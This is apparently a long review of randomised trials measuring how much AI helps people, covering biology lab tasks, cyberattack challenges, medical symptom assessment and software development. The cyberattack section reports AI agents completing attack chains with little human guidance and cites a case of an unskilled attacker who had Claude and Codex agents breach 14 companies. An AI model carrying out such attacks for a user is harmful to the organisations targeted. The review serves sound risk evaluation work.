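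The trial does not support a simple version of the manual-skill explanation. Active Site had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, and this was the task with the best evidence that models helped. The model group did slightly worse at DNA assembly, which began with a decision that required no manual skill.

**Wrong answers** from the models are the best-supported explanation for the DNA task results, as Active Site also found that models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. They explain less about the other tasks. For example, people with models did somewhat better at producing the virus, but more than four in five still failed.

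Four hours of general training may not have taught participants to use the models well. They also had to work out what to ask, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants had ready-made questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling poor prompts than 2026 models are. A wrong answer could therefore result from both an unclear question and a model that could not make up for it, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

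The trial left too little time for work on the virus, which participants could start only after they had succeeded at growing cells. Half of the internet-only group had done so by about day 45, when little more than a week remained. The model group reached the same point by about day 31. A longer trial would probably have raised success rates in both groups. The model group might have used its head start to finish more of the work, or the internet-only group might equally have caught up.

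The small number of participants explains why the estimate is so uncertain, but not why about 94 per cent of people failed to complete the core tasks. Active Site calculated that its trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 280 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 6 to 12 per cent with a one-sided test.

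The evidence suggests that the mid-2025 models helped modestly with some tasks and failed at an important decision in another. Because the trial varied only access to the models, it cannot separate the contributions of time, prompting and manual skill. Separating them would require more groups, such as one with more training or one given correct written instructions and no model. The group with correct instructions would be especially useful, because wrong advice could not explain its failures.

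### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and they expect that future studies might find greater uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it is based on tests of the models' advice, not on a new comparison between people. Better advice could help more novices reach the practical work but still leave them struggling with it, or it could also help them correct practical errors.

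Active Site has said it is committed to repeating and refining the trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described human trials with more advanced models as future work. Until the 2025 trial is repeated, it is best used as a baseline for how often novices succeed with the internet alone. It is much less informative about how often they would succeed with a current model.

### Cost, timing and coverage

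Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, described its practical lessons in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can run such a complicated operation, a greater obstacle than money.

Righetti compares the cost with that of two leading biology benchmarks, which he puts at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model, but he points out that models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. The benchmark can then no longer show that a model is less capable than an expert, so developers have to pay for a new one.

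Timing is harder to fix. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while this trial needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and the transcript analysis followed nine months later.

Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that developers apply to each model. If a trial found a serious problem, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. He acknowledges that this works only if the release is reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer cannot withdraw copies of a model it has published for download. Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they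 are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

He says that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are in place, since most of the costs are fixed. That is true if the new model is added to the list participants can choose from. Comparing models would require a separate group for each, and the 2025 trial was already too small to compare two groups precisely.

The trial directly addressed one threat model, in which a novice tries to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a complete project, and they could not ask another person for help. The trial also provides little evidence about experts who use AI to design something new, a question Righetti considers important but much harder to study. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to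 define in original research than in an established procedure.

Righetti also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. Real users might have months to learn how to use a model, or might benefit from tools that other people build around it. But they would also have to find and equip a laboratory, which Active Site's participants did not have to do.

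## Cyberattack tasks: RAND's uplift study

A novice can ask a chatbot how to do laboratory work but still has to do it by hand. An attack on a computer network takes place entirely on computers, so a model may be able to carry it out as well as explain it. In a RAND trial that ended in January 2026, people used models as chatbots for cyberattack tasks and gained little clear benefit. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and act on the results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that by April, agents could solve the same tasks with very little human guidance.

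### RAND's trial of 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than experts. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial, and RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants were either novices or technical users, and a few of the technical users had some background in cybersecurity.

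The tasks were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which people prove they have broken into a practice system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. They covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND built three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through an attack from start to finish. It recorded how far they got and how long they took.

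| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

Most of the estimates, including those for speed, were not statistically significant. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, even with eight hours to work on them, so these results show only that the chatbots of 2025 did not make those chains easy.

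The larger gain for novices is weak evidence that AI narrows the gap between skill levels. If the two tiers were equal in size, each had about 39 people per condition. The 95 per cent margin of error could then be as large as 22 percentage points either way for each tier's uplift, and 31 points either way for the 13-point difference in uplift between the tiers.

Another weakness of the speed figures is that they cover only people who finished, and access to AI may change who finishes. If AI helped some slower people complete a challenge they would otherwise have failed, including their times would make the gain in speed look smaller than it was.

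Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those people, about a fifth of the AI group, lost time because they needed three or more follow-up messages. As in RAND's 2024 study, the treatment included the models' safeguards.

### Meta's volunteers and the effect of skill

An earlier trial had produced a similar hint that novices gain more. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine using a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The team counted how many of four phases each person completed: reconnaissance, identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining full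 control.

The 31 novices completed 32 phases in the first hour and 39 in the second, an increase of 22 per cent (p = 0.34). Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75). No novice completed all four phases in either hour.

The model always came second, so its effect is mixed up with the effect of having already practised for an hour:

change from first hour to second = uplift + effect of going second

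The effect of going second includes learning, fatigue and, when a session overran, time pressure. Meta randomised the order of the machines, which dealt with differences in their difficulty but not with the effect of going second. If half the participants had used the model first, their change from the first machine to the second would have been that effect minus the uplift. Half the difference between the two groups' changes would then have isolated the uplift, provided that using the model first did not alter how people worked without it afterwards.

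Novices probably learned more from the first hour than experts did, and that alone could explain why only novices improved. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw a sound conclusion about the cause from this design.

Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, as did 17 of the 31 experts. But the volunteers' ratings of the model were only very weakly correlated with how much faster they worked with it, so their impressions could not replace measurement.

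### Finding the bottleneck

In RAND's trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Onboarding uplift could increase the number of attacks even if each attacker's chance of success stayed the same. A trial cannot measure that increase, because the researchers decide how many people make an attempt.

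However, help with an early step adds few completed attacks if a later step still stops nearly everyone. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend measuring uplift on bottleneck tasks, where a little could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

The search for a bottleneck can start with a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques and the stages of the attack. They should then mark the stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. This depends on expert judgement, which a trial can check by calculating a pass rate for each stage in the comparison group:

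pass rate at stage k = people who complete stage k ÷ people who reach stage k

The stage with the lowest pass rate is a candidate. But pass rates for late stages are biased upward, because the people who reach them are more capable than average, and a stage that nobody reaches has no pass rate. Researchers can avoid both problems by starting some participants at a later stage, with the earlier work already done.

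ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors* describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Higher-risk users concentrated their use of AI on stages that demand time, oversight or quick decisions, many of which come after the initial break-in. This suggests that attackers find AI's help valuable at those stages, but the data cover only people whom Anthropic caught and don't show which stages they failed to complete.

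### What tests of the model alone leave out

A "script kiddie" is a low-skilled attacker who relies on code that other people wrote. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a benchmark of eight tasks that such a person might attempt. The researchers divided each task into steps that looked harmless on their own, and experts checked that the steps were feasible. Ten models rarely refused the steps, and most produced functionally complete code.

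This part of the work involved no human participants. The researchers had already divided the project into workable steps, which takes some of the knowledge that a novice lacks. As with other benchmarks, no novice had to get the code working, and the researchers did not compare the results with what people could do without the model.

Some model-only tests include a version of that last comparison. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measures whether models give actionable information relative to a standard web search. This compares sources of information, but doesn't test what a person would do with either. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on measuring harmful uplift in people.

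Alongside the benchmark, Che and colleagues ran a human study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks. People with code from a model got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which combined separate estimates for each task, gave a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform one without it (interval 46 to 72 per cent). That interval includes an even chance, so the strength of the evidence depends on which analysis is used.

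Weaker performers again seemed to benefit more. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of their gap to the top performers. If the team ranked people by their internet-only results, some of this improvement is regression to the mean, because people who did unusually badly once would tend to do better the next time anyway.

These tasks were small and chosen to be ones that a novice could do, whereas RAND's participants had to link many steps together. Models could therefore help novices with parts of an attack and still make little difference to whether they complete the whole attack.

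### When a simulated network is a fair stand-in

Every practice network simplifies real ones, and this distorts the measured uplift if it affects people with and without AI differently. For instance, a CTF challenge always contains a flaw to find. This probably favours a model that can quickly suggest many possible flaws, whereas on a well-maintained network all of its suggestions might be wrong.

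The size of the task matters for a similar reason. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that evaluations must go beyond isolated challenges, and tests whether AI systems can extend an initial break-in across an internal network. The UK AI Security Institute has built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts.

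In many of these simulations, nobody is defending the network. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although this costs more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports experiments with AI attackers and defenders. A defender's effect depended on the scenario and the quality of its actions. The attacking agents were also less stealthy than their instructions required, so the experiments probably overstated how often defenders would detect an attack. An experienced person supervising the agent might correct this behaviour where a novice would not, and a simulation without defenders would not reveal that difference.

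In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines rather than a simulated one. The agents had more false positives than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. False positives matter little in an exercise with one known flaw, but on a network that large someone has to check each of them. Researchers cannot fully reset a live network, however, so participants may not all face the same conditions.

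### When the user delegates the attack

For RAND's follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and the researchers intervened only minimally, to deal with stalled processes. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now complete these challenges.

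That is plausible, but no novices took part, and a novice might not recognise a stalled process or might give up too soon. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target system. RAND moved from chatbots to agents and from older to newer models at the same time, so the two studies cannot show how much each change contributed.

Delegation changes what an uplift study estimates. If users hand over the whole task and the agent needs nothing more from them, their results are the agent's results:

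uplift ≈ P(agent succeeds alone) − P(person succeeds without the agent)

Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time whoever uses it, while novices succeed 10 per cent of the time without it and technical users 40 per cent. The uplift is then 80 percentage points for novices and 50 for technical users. Novices gain more only because they started lower, so researchers need to test only the comparison group, who work without the agent.

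People do not always delegate so completely. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, observed 41 participants using an AI assistant in a 24-hour university contest. Teams delegated larger pieces of work over time, but poor prompts and missing context often limited them more than the model's reasoning did. The best of 12 autonomous set-ups cost about $96 to run and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place. On these challenges, most teams would have scored higher by letting that agent work alone.

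A much larger contest suggests that skill can still matter. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. Teams chose whether to enter with an agent, so the differences may partly reflect which teams did so.

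Neither contest randomly assigned people to an agent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) addresses a question closer to that of an uplift study, but its main participant was the researcher, a systems engineer with no hacking experience who solved four of five challenges with an agent. One person's results cannot show the average effect of using an agent.

Outside these exercises, at least one unskilled attacker has delegated most of the work to AI agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers recovered from a compromised server. The attacker often gave only vague instructions and left the technical work to Claude. He revealed his full name by asking the agent to edit his CV, and the logs contain no evidence that he made any money. The case was discovered through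 his own mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how often such attackers succeed.

It does show that the user can still affect the outcome after the agent has done the technical work. A trial of delegation could randomly assign people to an agent, a chatbot or neither, and log every human intervention. Besides completion, it should record whether defenders detected the attack and whether the participant left identifying traces. Novices and experts might differ on those outcomes even if the same agent completed the attack for both.

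## Members of the public assessing medical symptoms: the Oxford trial

Someone who feels ill cannot hand the whole problem to a chatbot, as a user can sometimes hand a whole cyberattack to an agent. The chatbot has only the symptoms the person describes, and the person still has to decide what to do with its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people with that decision. People who used one chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their normal sources of information, and they were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms.

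### Ten scenarios and two questions

A preprint of the trial appeared in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 British adults through the online panel Prolific between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten short scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

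Participants then chose which of five levels of care the scenario called for, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition relevant to that choice. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answer, had listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' combined list.

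Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a comparison group who used whatever they normally would at home. They collected 600 responses from each group. People with a chatbot had to use it at least once per scenario, so the trial estimates the effect of using a model rather than of being offered one. The team also replaced 98 people whose model failed to respond, so the estimate applies to a chatbot that works.

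### What the models knew and what users answered

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

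The comparison group had 1.76 times the chatbot groups' odds of naming a relevant condition (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Fewer than 34.5 per cent of participants in each chatbot group named one, so the odds ratio implies a rate of at most about 48 per cent in the comparison group and an uplift of roughly −13 percentage points. The comparison group was also better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions.

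Participants chose the correct level of care in about 43 per cent of all answers, while random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time. The published test results imply that each chatbot changed the share of correct answers by less than two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way. A gain of more than about eight points is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a gain of three or four. The true margin is probably a little wider, because most participants answered two scenarios and the tests treated their answers as independent. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency of the situation.

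As in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better alone than with a user. But the fall from 95 per cent to under 34.5 per cent in identifying conditions may exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if any one condition matched, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when working alone, the scoring accounts for part of the gap. The level-of-care question allowed only one answer, and there the models' average lead over their users was at least 12 points, though the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

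### "Usual methods" as a comparison

Most of the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Medical trials often use a similar comparison called "usual care", in which control patients get whatever treatment they would have had anyway. This kind of comparison is suited to testing whether people would be better off asking a chatbot than doing what they do now.

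The drawback is that usual methods differ between places and change over time. The NHS website gives British readers advice suited to their health system, and the same chatbot might produce more uplift in a country without an equivalent. By 2024, according to a survey Bean and colleagues cite, one in six American adults asked chatbots for health information at least once a month. A future trial that let such people use their usual methods would partly compare one chatbot with another.

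Researchers can avoid this by specifying the alternative. Simmich, for example, had 97 adults in Queensland use either Microsoft Copilot or Google Search to answer questions about finding health care. A fixed comparison is easier to repeat, but it matches ordinary behaviour less closely, since people can normally move between sources.

Bean and colleagues also gave people a chatbot in place of their usual methods, whereas RAND and Active Site added models to the internet. These are different estimands:

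- replacing usual methods: E[Y(chatbot)] − E[Y(usual methods)]
- adding to them: E[Y(usual methods and chatbot)] − E[Y(usual methods)]

The negative result for naming medical conditions applies to using a chatbot instead of other sources. Someone who checked a chatbot's suggestions against the NHS website might do better than with either alone.

### Where the information was lost

A chatbot can help someone name a condition only if the user describes enough of the symptoms, the chatbot suggests something relevant and the user keeps the suggestion. Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find out where this broke down. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, and at most half of those conversations can have led to a correct answer:

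P(correct answer) ≈ P(model suggests a relevant condition) × P(user keeps it) ≈ 0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

The true proportion that users kept may be lower than half, because some of them would have known the condition anyway.

The team read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what users left out. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. This sample is enough to show that omissions were common, but the 53% figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

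*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-made case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. In the Oxford trial, users largely had to decide what to mention.

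The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. One recommended both an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar terms and got opposite advice. The chatbot correctly sent the user with the "worst headache ever" to hospital but told the one with a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

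Users also chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions users gave in their answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was more careful and withheld some information to test the chatbot's answer.

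### Why benchmarks and simulated users missed the problem

Bean and colleagues then asked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models almost always scored higher on these questions than their users did in the trial, and users sometimes scored below 20 per cent where the model had scored above 80 per cent. The benchmark scores also didn't predict which scenarios users would find difficult.

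An exam question already contains the important findings in medical language, so it tests what the models know but not how well they converse with users. Noise may also partly explain the lack of correlation, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. The models' solo scores predicted joint performance with users better in *ChatBench*, probably because those users had the complete question and could pass it on.

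Simulated users, which seem a closer substitute for participants, did much better than the real ones. The team had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time. Their scores for naming conditions in each scenario had no relationship to real people's scores.

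For the level of care, the simulation was more informative than Bean and colleagues' description of it as "only weakly predictive" suggests. The regression coefficient for GPT-4o was 0.33 ± 0.25. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either all right or all wrong, so the coefficient means that real users were roughly 33 percentage points more accurate in scenarios the simulated patients got right than in those they got wrong. The estimates for the other two models were 0.31 and 0.20, and neither clearly differed from zero. Such a simulation might help to identify difficult scenarios, but it cannot predict how many people will succeed.

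The uniform results also suggest that the simulation failed because every simulated patient was the same model with the same instructions, whereas people differ in what they notice, leave out and believe. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge. This is a particular problem for an uplift study, because the simulated comparison group would be a model with medical knowledge that had been instructed to act as if it had none. Bean and colleagues tried only one set of instructions, so a better simulation may be possible, but researchers would still need real participants to check it.

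Developers still rely on such tests. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes a triage chatbot from the University of California San Diego that researchers tested in more than 30,000 simulated conversations. It chose the correct medical flowchart about 84 per cent of the time and followed the steps with more than 99 per cent accuracy. These results do not show whether patients would choose better care with it.

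### Invented symptoms and the models of 2024

Participants in the Oxford trial were not ill and worked from written scenarios. A real patient can answer follow-up questions that a scenario does not cover, and has more reason to keep asking. Fear or pain might also make the patient's description worse. The lack of a personal stake affects the comparison group too, so it biases the uplift only if extra effort helps more with one source of information than another. Extra effort plausibly helps more with a chatbot, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to mention a symptom they left out. The scenarios also covered common conditions that many people would recognise unaided, and a chatbot might help more with rare illnesses.

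The trial's sample is less of a problem than those in misuse studies, because attackers do not volunteer for research. The target population was the general public, and the team matched each group to UK demographics. But members of an online panel may be more comfortable with chatbots than many patients are.

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could do, but warn that better benchmark scores might not help users. Newer models could even produce worse results, because a more knowledgeable model could give people longer answers to sort through. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a general practitioner on the team responds to the objection that the models are old by saying that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

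Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute one such finding, that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. They tested five newer models and attribute the result to the exam-style format, which made the chatbot pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, used ten simulated cases, five of them emergencies. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS's online symptom checker underestimated the urgency of one.

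Neither of these tests had participants, so they cannot show whether newer models help people. They are still relevant to the level-of-care question, because the 2024 models answered it correctly only 56.3 per cent of the time even without a user, and better advice could raise that ceiling. Newsmax reports that the Oxford team plans to repeat its study over time and in other countries and languages.

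### Tools that ask the questions

If users leave out important symptoms, a chatbot could interview them as a doctor would. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *SymptomAI*, with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four were designed to draw out more information. An agent's answer counted as correct if its five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the user-led version, and each was significantly better than it.

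Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, so the accuracy figures cover a small part of the randomised sample, although that part was similar to the rest in age, gender and weight. A bigger limitation for judging uplift is that the study scored the agent's list rather than what the user understood or did. It also had no group without AI. In the Oxford trial, if the models had suggested a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time and users had still kept only half of those suggestions, about 48 per cent of answers would have been correct. That is no better than the highest plausible figure for the comparison group, so a good interview might not be enough unless the result is also presented more clearly.

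People may at least tolerate the extra questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which describes the system that one of the SymptomAI agents adapted, found that participants valued being asked for context even when it delayed the answer by several turns. This finding reflects their perceptions and doesn't show whether the questions made their decisions more accurate.

In an earlier trial, participants saw advice without conversing with a chatbot. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people in Germany to choose among three levels of care for a case written by a real patient. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a dedicated symptom-assessment app, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent.

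The researchers had given ChatGPT the complete case, so users' omissions cannot explain why its advice did not help. The advice may have been no better than people's own judgement, or people may not have followed it. Ada's result shows that laypeople can benefit from a tool's advice, at least when someone else enters the symptoms. Kopka and colleagues had chosen Ada because it was among the best apps in earlier tests, so other symptom checkers might help less.

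Studies of real patients can measure what people do about their own symptoms. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises research on patients' intentions and the care they sought after using an AI symptom platform. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. But intentions can also change because symptoms ease or worsen, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the platform's effect.

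Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study at a Boston clinic in which 98 patients talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched the conversations as they happened. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, says the doctors corrected or added to as many as six of them. The study had no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift.

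## Experienced software developers: METR's trial and its redesign

Members of the public often cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong about their symptoms. The software developers in METR's 2025 trial were much better placed to judge AI's output, because they were working on projects they had known for years. They still took longer when they could use AI, though most believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR could no longer trust the design.

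### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI. They reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes made after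 another developer reviewed the code.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI increased completion time by 19 per cent, whereas everyone METR asked had expected it to fall.

| Source of estimate | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
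| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) |

The measured figure comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task looked beforehand:

log(time) = a + b × AI allowed + d × log(forecast time without AI)

The change in time is then eᵇ − 1. Without the adjustment, the average times differed by 34 per cent, partly because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder. Adjusting for the forecasts is safe because developers made them before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

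Developers misjudged AI's overall effect, but their forecasts were informative. Forecast and actual times correlated at about 0.6 in both conditions. AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected smaller savings.

### Randomising tasks instead of people

METR had each developer work both with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did in their biology study, but it randomly assigned the condition for each task instead of alternating. Comparing each person's work under both conditions matters most when a trial is small.

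Suppose Ana needs one hour for a typical task and Ben needs four, and AI saves each of them a quarter of that time.

| Design | Mean time with AI | Mean time without AI | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana gets AI | 0.75 hours | 4 hours | −81% |
| Only Ben gets AI | 3 hours | 1 hour | +200% |
| Each uses AI on half their tasks | 1.875 hours | 2.5 hours | −25% |

Only the last design recovers the true effect. The errors in the first two designs would largely cancel out with hundreds of developers, but METR had only 16.

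As in the biology study, the small sample still limits what the trial can show about similar people. The original confidence interval for the slowdown began at just 2 per cent, and it became somewhat wider when METR also allowed for chance variation in which developers took part. The evidence of a slowdown is therefore weaker for similar developers than for the 16 in the trial.

Randomising tasks also changes the estimand. The trial measured the effect of allowing AI on one task for a developer who could use it on about half of the others. A developer who always had AI might plan their work differently. The design also requires every participant to give up AI on about half of their tasks, which caused little trouble in early 2025.

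### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues compared subgroups, interviewed developers and labelled screen recordings to examine 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. They did not randomise any of the factors, and they describe the analysis as speculative.

The first of the five is over-optimism. Developers were free to stop using AI if they noticed it slowing them down, but they believed it was helping. This explains why the slowdown persisted, but something else must have made the tools slow to use.

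Unreliable output is the most direct candidate explanation for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, and 56 per cent said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. On tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Familiarity with the project also seems to have mattered, as the slowdown was greater on tasks that developers already knew how to do. Becker and colleagues consider this moderate evidence.

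The other two factors are the size and complexity of the projects and the unwritten knowledge they required. One developer said that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual backwards compatibility case, which the model had no information about. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from what developers said and from comparisons with earlier trials on simpler projects. The developers also wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, so their explanations of why it didn't may be unreliable.

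The ten unresolved explanations include several ways in which the experiment itself might have affected the result:

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Being in a study led developers to overuse AI | Some said it did | Those reporting normal use had a similar slowdown |
| The tasks were unusual | They were shorter than normal work | This could have helped or hindered AI |
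| AI led developers to do more than the task required | 47% more code per forecast hour, not significant | Those who reported this slowed down less |
| Developers chose the order of their tasks | They might have left AI-allowed tasks until they were tired | Nobody reported doing so |
| Keen AI users stayed away | One participant was unlikely to return because of the no-AI tasks | Nobody raised this during recruitment |
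| Developers traded speed for ease | 69% kept using Cursor after the study | Accounts of effort were mixed |
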